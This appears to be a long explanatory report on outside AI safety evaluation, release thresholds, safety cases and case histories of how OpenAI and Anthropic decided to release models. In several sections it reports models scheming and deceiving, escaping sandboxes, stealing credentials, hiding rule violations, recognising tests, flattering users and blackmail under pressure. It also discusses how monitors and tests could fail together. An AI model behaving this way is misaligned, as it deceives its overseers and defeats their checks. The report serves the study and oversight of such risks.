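An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access to internal systems, and so doesn't have to wait for a finished model. On 12 September 2026, after the summer's incidents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to bringing in such evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, with "employee-like access".

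Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make about a model, and argues that outsiders need deep and lasting access to verify them. The claims are that training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' controls, that strong tests found no tendency to do so, that the model never tried it during internal use, and that its reasoning is readable enough for someone to notice if it did. An outsider with a week's access to a finished model could test the second claim but could say little about the other three, which depend on training data, internal records and the company's monitors.

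Publication was harder to agree on. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) says that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The difficulty is real because details of how a company trains a model can be both commercially valuable and necessary for judging its risks.

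Anthropic reached an agreement with METR first, in October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company will generally try to share architectural details when there is a strong enough reason. Anthropic has no veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

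Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can redact their reports. METR is in the highest tier. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier for now.

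OpenAI announced its four assessors on 16 November. Their tasks are quite different:

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it will have access to |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged |
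| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that the company's tests and monitors missed | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, which the announcement does not define further |

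Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months, which is roughly 500 working days in total if they work full time. This is a great improvement on METR and Redwood Research's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, for which three researchers had six days on site, or 18 working days in total. Those three had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

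Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part. If the two disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly.

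Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which outsiders have no other way to check. The committee, which is outside the management, will get the complete version, but the public won't. Transluce can at least publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

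Apollo has also agreed to restrict what it publishes from conversations with employees. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's explanation that it can publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can disclose that the company declined to confirm something. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings. But if an employee describes a problem that left no written trace, the report may include only a note that something is missing.

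### How far this meets the pledge

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

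Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI approves team members, chooses whom they may interview and sets different terms for each group. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the assessors themselves published most of the terms the article criticises. Approving team members is the least troubling of these, since any company would screen outsiders before giving them access to unreleased models. Controlling interviews is more serious, because employees know which records an outsider should request.

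Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but points out that none of the four will check whether the company follows its own safety practices. OpenAI also acknowledges in a footnote that METR's part is smaller than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who were closely involved in the Hugging Face inquiry, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. All three researchers regard the announcement as a retreat from Altman's promise. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they could make other employees reluctant to talk even to approved assessors.

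Anthropic's arrangement with METR, on its published terms, comes much closer to what both companies promised. METR published two reviews of parts of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. The second covered Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its own research, and NPR reports that it raised concerns in the field and led some to call for new regulation. OpenAI had not announced its assessors by then. In early 2027 it plans a follow-up with Transluce that should have broader access and cover how test results affect release decisions.

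### Can invited testers be independent?

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He attributes short testing periods and limited access to this dependence. A developer doesn't need to threaten evaluators, because they know that a harsh report could delay or prevent their access to the next model, and that they have much less to offer without access to unreleased models. The developer can also choose the groups it finds easiest to work with.

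Refusing a developer's money makes an outside tester more independent, but the tester still relies on the developer for access. METR takes no funding from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It could withstand losing any one developer's goodwill better than a small firm could, but it can't buy access to an unreleased model.

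There is good evidence that this dependence has not silenced testers. METR has published weaknesses in both companies' monitoring, and its November review was inconvenient for Anthropic. But people outside these organizations cannot count any findings that testers softened, or any requests they never made because they expected a refusal.

One response is for testers to publish the conditions they work under. Transluce will describe its conditions using the AEF‑1 standard, and Apollo calls its right to explain the limits on its work an essential part of its agreement. This puts some pressure on the developer, since a refusal will appear in the report. Readers can also judge how much weight to give a favourable conclusion. Disclosure doesn't provide the missing evidence, though, and a developer with something serious to hide might well accept the embarrassment of refusing.

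OpenAI's announcement provides for disclosure of conflicts of interest and for cooling-off periods. Anthropic says that its evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally, Clubic reports. That is hard to reconcile with the first embedded evaluator it named, the consulting firm Accenture. In September, ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* described a deal in which each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, a test Accenture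 would fail. Goodfire might have failed it too if it had accepted a takeover by OpenAI, which The Information reported that OpenAI had considered at a price of more than $5 billion.

Some critics want governments to require outside audits, and a comparison made by Anthropic supports their case. The company likens embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners, narrow their questions or ask them to leave. Requiring audits would not be enough to give AI evaluators the same independence, because a developer that commissioned its own audit could still choose a lenient auditor. Critics of private AI auditors point to such conflicts of interest in accounting.

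To end the dependence, someone other than the developer would have to choose the assessor and set the minimum access and time. Developers could reasonably ask for protection in return, since assessors may also work for their rivals and are targets for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, though the key only gave access to public models. A regulator would also have trouble finding assessors, because the field is small and many of its best-known organisations already work with the companies they would have to judge.

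## Turning results into a release decision

The developer decides what to do about the test results, even if someone else ran the tests. It first compares them with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it has said in advance it will require stronger safeguards, and keeps a safety margin to allow for error and later progress. It then judges whether the safeguards would hold and estimates the risk that would remain. The developer can then release the model widely, limit it to some users, delay it or stop work on it.

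### From a test score to a threshold

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, sets two thresholds in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

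No test measures such abilities directly. OpenAI therefore sets scores on its automated tests in advance, which it calls indicative thresholds. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from several departments. If the model stays below every indicative threshold, the group may conclude that the model has not reached the capability threshold. If the model exceeds one, the group can decide that the model has reached the capability threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study.

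OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, points out that some tests can help rule out that a model has crossed a threshold but can't establish that it has. A model may therefore score too high for the tests to clear it, even though nobody has shown that it is dangerous. The safety margin determines what the company does with such a model.

OpenAI leaves a safety margin in two ways. It regards the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, since users may later find better methods. It also says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Anthropic similarly assumes that its recent models have reached CB‑1, its lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons.

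A developer can also set an alert threshold below the level it thinks is dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that a model would be dangerous if it could solve 60% of a set of tasks. If the measured score could be 8 points too low, and better tools could add 10 points before the next test, the alert threshold should be 42%. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 uses early-warning tests with alert thresholds for this purpose.

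A wide margin also leads developers to treat harmless models as if they had crossed the threshold. This is a small burden if crossing it only means switching on filters the company already has, but a large one if it means halting development. Developers therefore have more reason to resist a margin at the higher thresholds, where an error would do the most damage.

OpenAI may change what it measures. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) describes a 30 November essay in which the company calls perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, the most promising basis for capability thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI considers it the closest thing it has to a model's IQ. It could help where models have outgrown the existing tests. But it measures general ability, so two models with the same perplexity could differ widely in what they can do in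 a laboratory or a computer network. OpenAI proposes that the criteria for passing the first threshold focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

### Judging the safeguards

Once a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI's staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk. The company can argue that malicious users won't get dangerous help, that monitors will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people will have access. For harm caused by the model itself, it can argue, for example, that the model can't carry out such harm alone, that it reliably follows instructions, or that oversight would stop it. The advisory group can then recommend the release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or recommend stronger safeguards or a different kind of release.

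Under the governance framework, OpenAI also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable changes would invalidate that reasoning. This is good practice because staff then know when to reopen the decision. But neither framework quantifies acceptable risk. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" risk, and careful readers of the same reports could disagree about whether the safeguards meet that standard.

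### What a clean result is worth

How much risk remains after a clean result depends on how good the test was. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before anyone tests it. The test raises a false alarm for 5% of safe models and misses a fifth of dangerous ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous anyway is

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3%.

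Now suppose that the testers had too little time to get the model to do its best, so that the test misses three fifths of dangerous models. The chance becomes

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 6.6%.

A system card could report the same clean result in both cases.

Whether 2.3% is low enough depends on what the release puts at stake. Suppose that a wide release would bring benefits worth $200 million but cause $10 billion of harm if the model were dangerous. A limited release to vetted customers would bring $20 million, with possible harm of $250 million. Multiplying the possible harm by the chance that the model is dangerous gives the expected harm:

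| Evidence (all figures invented) | Chance that the model is dangerous | Expected harm of a wide release (benefit: $200 million) | Expected harm of a limited release (benefit: $20 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 10% | $1,000 million | $25 million |
| Passed the weaker test | 6.6% | $656 million | $16 million |
| Passed the better test | 2.3% | $229 million | $6 million |

Without a test, neither release is worth the risk. After either test, only the limited release is. The chance of danger must be below 8% to justify the limited release ($20 million divided by $250 million) and below 2% to justify the wide one. OpenAI made a similar choice in November 2026. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company gave GPT‑6 Cyber, a model it rates as Critical, only to a small group of vetted customers.

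A limited release also produces evidence. Suppose vetted customers would expose a dangerous model 70% of the time, and they find no sign of danger. After the better test, the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 2.3% to about 0.7%, which is low enough for a wide release. After the weaker one, it falls from 6.6% to about 2.1%, which is still slightly too high. A 70% detection rate is plausible for an agent that damages its users' files, but far too optimistic for a model whose main danger is helping terrorists, since the developer has chosen customers who are unlikely to be terrorists.

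For a real model, nobody knows what the initial 10% figure should be or how many dangerous models the test would miss. Many people would also refuse to weigh commercial benefits against mass deaths. People can still use the calculation to find out what they disagree about. One person may think the test is poor, while another trusts the test but thinks a mistake would be catastrophic.

False alarms matter too. With the better test, 36% of the models held back would be safe, and a developer under pressure to release can always argue that its model is one of them.

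### Who decides

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Under OpenAI's framework, the leadership can also appoint the group's members and make decisions without its participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and reverse a decision, but a release doesn't require its prior approval, so the committee can stop a bad release only if it learns of the decision in time. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also oversees the risks for EU purposes.

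In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the release decision jointly to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision and the evidence for it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors. Since rewriting the policy in February 2026, the company has explained much of its reasoning in periodic risk reports. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the August report and other non-public data.

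Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework requires a corporate governance body to find the safety case adequate before the general release of a model that has reached one of the company's thresholds. Meta's 2025 framework, since superseded, left the risk rating to a review by senior decision-makers.

Of the four procedures, OpenAI's has the clearest check, a written right to reverse a decision, although one person can make the first decision. None of the four gives a vote to anyone outside the company.

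On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was also rewriting its own rules, the Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* says this was because models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document much of which dates from 2023. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by the end of November, which leaves the April 2025 version in force.

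The delay matters because the April 2025 version requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed Astra at Critical for cybersecurity under the existing framework and described the safeguards for that level in the same post. OpenAI can argue that it met the condition, since the framework doesn't require it to specify the safeguards in any particular place. But outsiders had no standard published before the result to check the safeguards against.

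### Safety cases as an alternative

Thresholds tie safeguards to what a model can do. A safety case breaks the claim that a system is safe enough into smaller claims that can each be supported with evidence. This approach is attractive now that models get nearly full marks on many tests of dangerous abilities, because developers can base the argument on good behaviour and strong controls even if a model has those abilities.

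Anthropic's August 2026 risk report comes close to this form, with its eight claims about misalignment. The company reassessed each claim for Mythos 5.2 and found some weaker than before. A reader who disagrees can therefore point to the exact claim, which is much harder with an overall verdict of "low risk".

A weakened claim matters more if the other claims could fail along with it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a catastrophe can happen only if a severely misaligned model gets past both the alignment tests and the monitors, and that each has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1%. But a model that can tell when people are watching might fool both. If the monitors fail 60% of the time when the tests have failed, the chance that both fail is 6%. Anthropic's view that its conclusions have more support than they need is therefore right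 only to the extent that the supports are independent.

OpenAI's September post on safety cases is more practical. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises its guidelines for reinforcement learning runs. Under these guidelines, developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating and store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. They should use checkpoints of their own models to look for gaps in the sandboxes. They should also track how often a model recognises tests, and set the rates at which they will block the run.

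The proposed approval process for training runs differs from the one for releases. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, would review the safety case, and each should be able to veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would be accountable in their performance reviews for the safety case and any incidents. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

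Giving each manager a veto is a stronger check than a recommendation to the chief executive, because any one of them can stop the work. But the managers all work for the same employer, and the guidelines cover neither internal use nor public release. The guidelines also resemble a checklist, so a developer could follow all of them without showing that the remaining risk is low. OpenAI says it is still working on a framework to codify the practices.

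Safety cases have a weakness that thresholds avoid, at least in principle. A company can publish a threshold before it knows the test results, but it usually writes a safety case after it has a model it wants to use. An outside reviewer then has to judge an argument for which the company chose both the claims and the evidence.

### The dispute over Mythos 5.2 and research speed

Thresholds set in advance don't always prevent such arguments. Anthropic has a threshold for models that speed up AI research, on the theory that dangers could then appear faster than people can find and deal with them. A model can reach it by fully automating the company's research or by doubling the pace of progress. In November 2026 Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had done neither.

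Anthropic's estimate was close to the limit. Mowshowitz quotes it as 1.88 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Anthropic fitted the trend 100 times, and 32 of the fits gave at least twice the earlier pace.

A few days earlier, METR had published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks inside the company, studied results for unreleased models and data on staff and computing power, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

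METR concluded overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the gain, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR gave very little weight to informal polls in which staff using the newest model said they worked about 12 times as fast.

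The estimate varies considerably with the method. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Only the upper part of that range is above Anthropic's threshold of 2, and 1.4 is well below it. The interval from 1.62 to 2.28 therefore understates the uncertainty.

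Anthropic has two reasonable arguments that METR's figure of 1.9 does not settle the matter. The first is that the figure includes a newer internal model, Model 4, while Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3. The second is that METR tested an early version of Model 3 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

The second concerns the cause of the acceleration. The system card's finding is about how much using the model speeds up research, and METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would bring the pace to about 1.7. The same calculation for the top of Anthropic's interval gives about 2.0.

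Mowshowitz still rejects the finding, because a company whose interval includes 2 can't rule out that it has reached 2. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further. In a comment Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, she wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already, from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy. METR is more cautious in its formal review of the August risk report. It agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

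METR (2026) had already disputed Anthropic's reasoning on this risk in May, objecting that the company's February argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said in response to the November assessment that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He promised a report on where the company stands relative to its policy.

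The company partly conceded the point the day after it released Mythos 5.2, when it updated its S‑1, the filing in which a company preparing to sell shares in the United States describes its business and risks. The threshold applies when Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]" a given acceleration. According to the passage Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic had decided that it met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not what it had observed in current models.

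The two statements are compatible, since Mythos 5.2 may fall just short of a doubling while its successors exceed one. But if expectations count, a finding about one model could not have shown that the company was below the threshold, and anyone who read only the system card would have got the wrong impression.

The finding also left no safety margin. Anthropic's estimates had risen from at least 1.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 in September to 1.7 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 1.88 for Mythos 5.2. Some of the increase may come from adding data on newer internal models, but a margin for later progress should also have covered the next increase. Anthropic gave itself the benefit of the doubt over research speed, which it doesn't do over CB‑1.

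Outsiders can't settle the remaining disputes, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish defends the redactions by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster, which would increase the danger. Both reasons are plausible, so it's impossible to tell how much the redactions protect the public and how much the business.

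The same pace would count differently at OpenAI. To reach its High threshold for self-improvement, a model only has to help as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Its Critical threshold requires either a superhuman research agent or the ability to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A doubling is well short of that fivefold speedup. Two companies could therefore report opposite findings about equally capable models.

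### What the law can stop

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to a legal rule about when a company may release a model. A company that signs it must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, include a safety margin, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. It may develop or release the model only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it has to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or keep it off the market.

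The company defines the tiers and makes the judgement, so the Code largely requires it to meet its own standard. The AI Act itself gives the European Commission stronger powers. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models and require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

Some of the company standards are incomplete. OpenAI's governance framework has three tiers each for cyber attacks, weapons and loss of control, although OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. The framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation, one of the risks the Code specifies. OpenAI believes monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than tests beforehand. It may be right, but this leaves it without a level of manipulative ability at which it would hold a model back.

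California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. They don't need state approval to release a model, but they must follow their published frameworks, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if they don't. A promise in a framework to withhold a model under certain conditions therefore has some legal force in California until the company amends it.

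The law also sets a lower threshold for catastrophe than OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework. It covers a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the Preparedness Framework starts at harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI keeps both frameworks and calls the voluntary one the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

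The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes before signing it, and the final law drops that ban and instead follows California in requiring developers to publish frameworks and report incidents.

### Commercial pressure

A developer that delays a model loses sales, and a rival may release something just as dangerous anyway. Company policies now openly allow for this. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and it no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. It argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the world will be less safe.

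OpenAI's framework has a narrower clause that lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

The reasoning behind both policies is sound for a single company on a single occasion, since withholding a model prevents little harm if customers can get the same help elsewhere. It works badly as a general rule, because if each developer may relax its safeguards when another has, the least careful developer sets the standard for all. OpenAI's conditions slow this process by requiring the company to keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's and to explain itself in public. Anthropic's test is harder for outsiders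 to apply, since the models that would show which company is ahead may be unreleased. METR's 2025 comparison of twelve company policies listed conditions for halting development among their common elements, but such a condition is much weaker if it depends on a company's lead than if it depends only on danger.

California claims that commercial pressure has already done harm. It sued OpenAI in November 2026, and Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face incident just one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". ITPro reports that he accuses the company of an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability. These are allegations, and the total of 80 depends on what the state counts as an incident.

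OpenAI's public account of its conduct is very different. In the 30 November essay, OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety and security work, and that this was a real competitive setback (The Free Press Journal summarises the passage). It also says it often has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, and it wants shared rules so that caution doesn't put a company at a disadvantage.

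The pause is evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up time and money for safety. It is weak evidence about release decisions, because the company stopped only after a model had escaped its sandbox, when continuing would also have been costly. Holding back GPT‑6.1 Astra before any customer had used it is better evidence. To judge the state's claim about the company's culture, a court would need to see what the advisory group recommended before each release and how often the leadership overruled it. OpenAI's framework requires the company to document those recommendations and decisions, so the records should exist.

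## Six release decisions and what followed

OpenAI and Anthropic have described some of their release decisions in enough detail for outsiders to follow them from the first tests to the consequences, though OpenAI's internal records are not public. The six decisions below span April 2025 to September 2026.

### GPT‑4o, April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company tested updates to GPT‑4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Automated tests measured its maths, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff talked to it in what they called a "vibe check". Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Finally, a small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product.

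The April update did well on the automated tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with people. OpenAI had published rules against sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk for some time, but no test before release measured it. The company chose to rely on the figures over the testers' impressions. Its account does not name the person who decided.

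OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Besides flattering people, the model was validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

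The cause of the sycophancy also helps explain why the A/B test missed it. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this and other changes together weakened the reward that had limited sycophancy. The A/B test relied partly on the same ratings. If people tend to approve of flattery, a model trained to win approval will flatter them more and then do well in a test of approval, so testers needed a measure that the model had not already been trained to satisfy.

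Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". OpenAI conceded that the launch was "the wrong call". It promised to test for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates; it had not announced this one. It also said it would block a launch over faults such as deception or unreliability, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results were good.

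### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Four weeks after the GPT‑4o rollout began, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. This time the doubts had come from outside the company and were much more specific. Anthropic's own tests covered misuse, the model's safety as an agent, and its tendency to exploit flaws in how a task is scored. They also included the company's first detailed alignment assessment. To reduce the risk of missing problems, Anthropic hired Apollo Research to examine an early version's ability and inclination to commit sabotage.

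Apollo found that this version schemed and deceived "at such high rates that we advise against deploying this model". Fortune (2025) reported the advice from the system card two days after the release. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing it, since Google and OpenAI had recently been criticized for releasing models with late or missing cards.

Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4 further and then released it under ASL‑3, a set of stronger safeguards in its policy. The company called this step "precautionary and provisional" because it had not established whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold that required ASL‑3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision jointly, under the policy then in force. Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, needed only the less demanding ASL‑2.

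ASL‑3 did not address Apollo's concern, however, because its filters were meant to stop users getting help with weapons and would do little about a model that deceived the people it worked for. To address deception, Anthropic relied on the further training and its own tests. A commenter quoted in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, found it strange that Anthropic did not bring Apollo back to test the final version, but considered companies far worse if they neither admit such risks nor take reasonable measures against them.

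A second test by Apollo would have been the most direct check on whether the training had worked. It might also have found something new, because an obvious fault in an early version can hide subtler ones. *Notes on Claude 4 System Card*, a post on LessWrong, points out that testers may blame a known problem, such as a model's excessive deference to its operator's instructions, for behaviour that has another cause. Its author still thought Claude 4 was quite unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

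Problems with both the model and its safeguards emerged later. Anthropic's blackmail experiment, published that June, showed that the released model could still behave very badly under pressure. The weapons filters turned out not to cover contractors' conversations. Anthropic also had to correct the system card's figures for a test with impossible coding tasks.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

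Anthropic was concerned about how good Claude Mythos Preview was at hacking. hugobowne, summarizing the system card in *Overview*, reports that the model solved every task in Cybench, a hacking benchmark. In a test of attacks on the Firefox browser, it succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 15.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, which was two months older. Earlier versions of Mythos Preview had also escaped from sandboxes, stolen credentials and covered up rule violations.

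Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to partners including Apple, Cisco, Google and JPMorganChase so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. It still published a 244-page system card, its first for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

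According to the newsletter Hybrid Horizons, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk as low and said its policy had not required it to restrict the release. The restriction was cautious and probably right, since repairs take time and a public release would have given the model to attackers at the same time as the people making the repairs. But Anthropic could have released the model widely without breaking its own rules, so the decision is weak evidence of what it would do with the next such model.

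Restricting access to a model only works if outsiders can't get in. According to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a post on a personal blog, members of a Discord group reached the model within about two months by guessing its web address and using a contractor's access. No test of the model itself could have revealed that weakness. In June Anthropic expanded the programme to 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. This gave more defenders access to the model, but it also added many more employees and contractors whose accounts an outsider might use.

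### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

That same month Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards to block dangerous requests. The company had tested the model together with Mythos 5, the version for vetted organisations, and found that the models often recognised when they were being tested.

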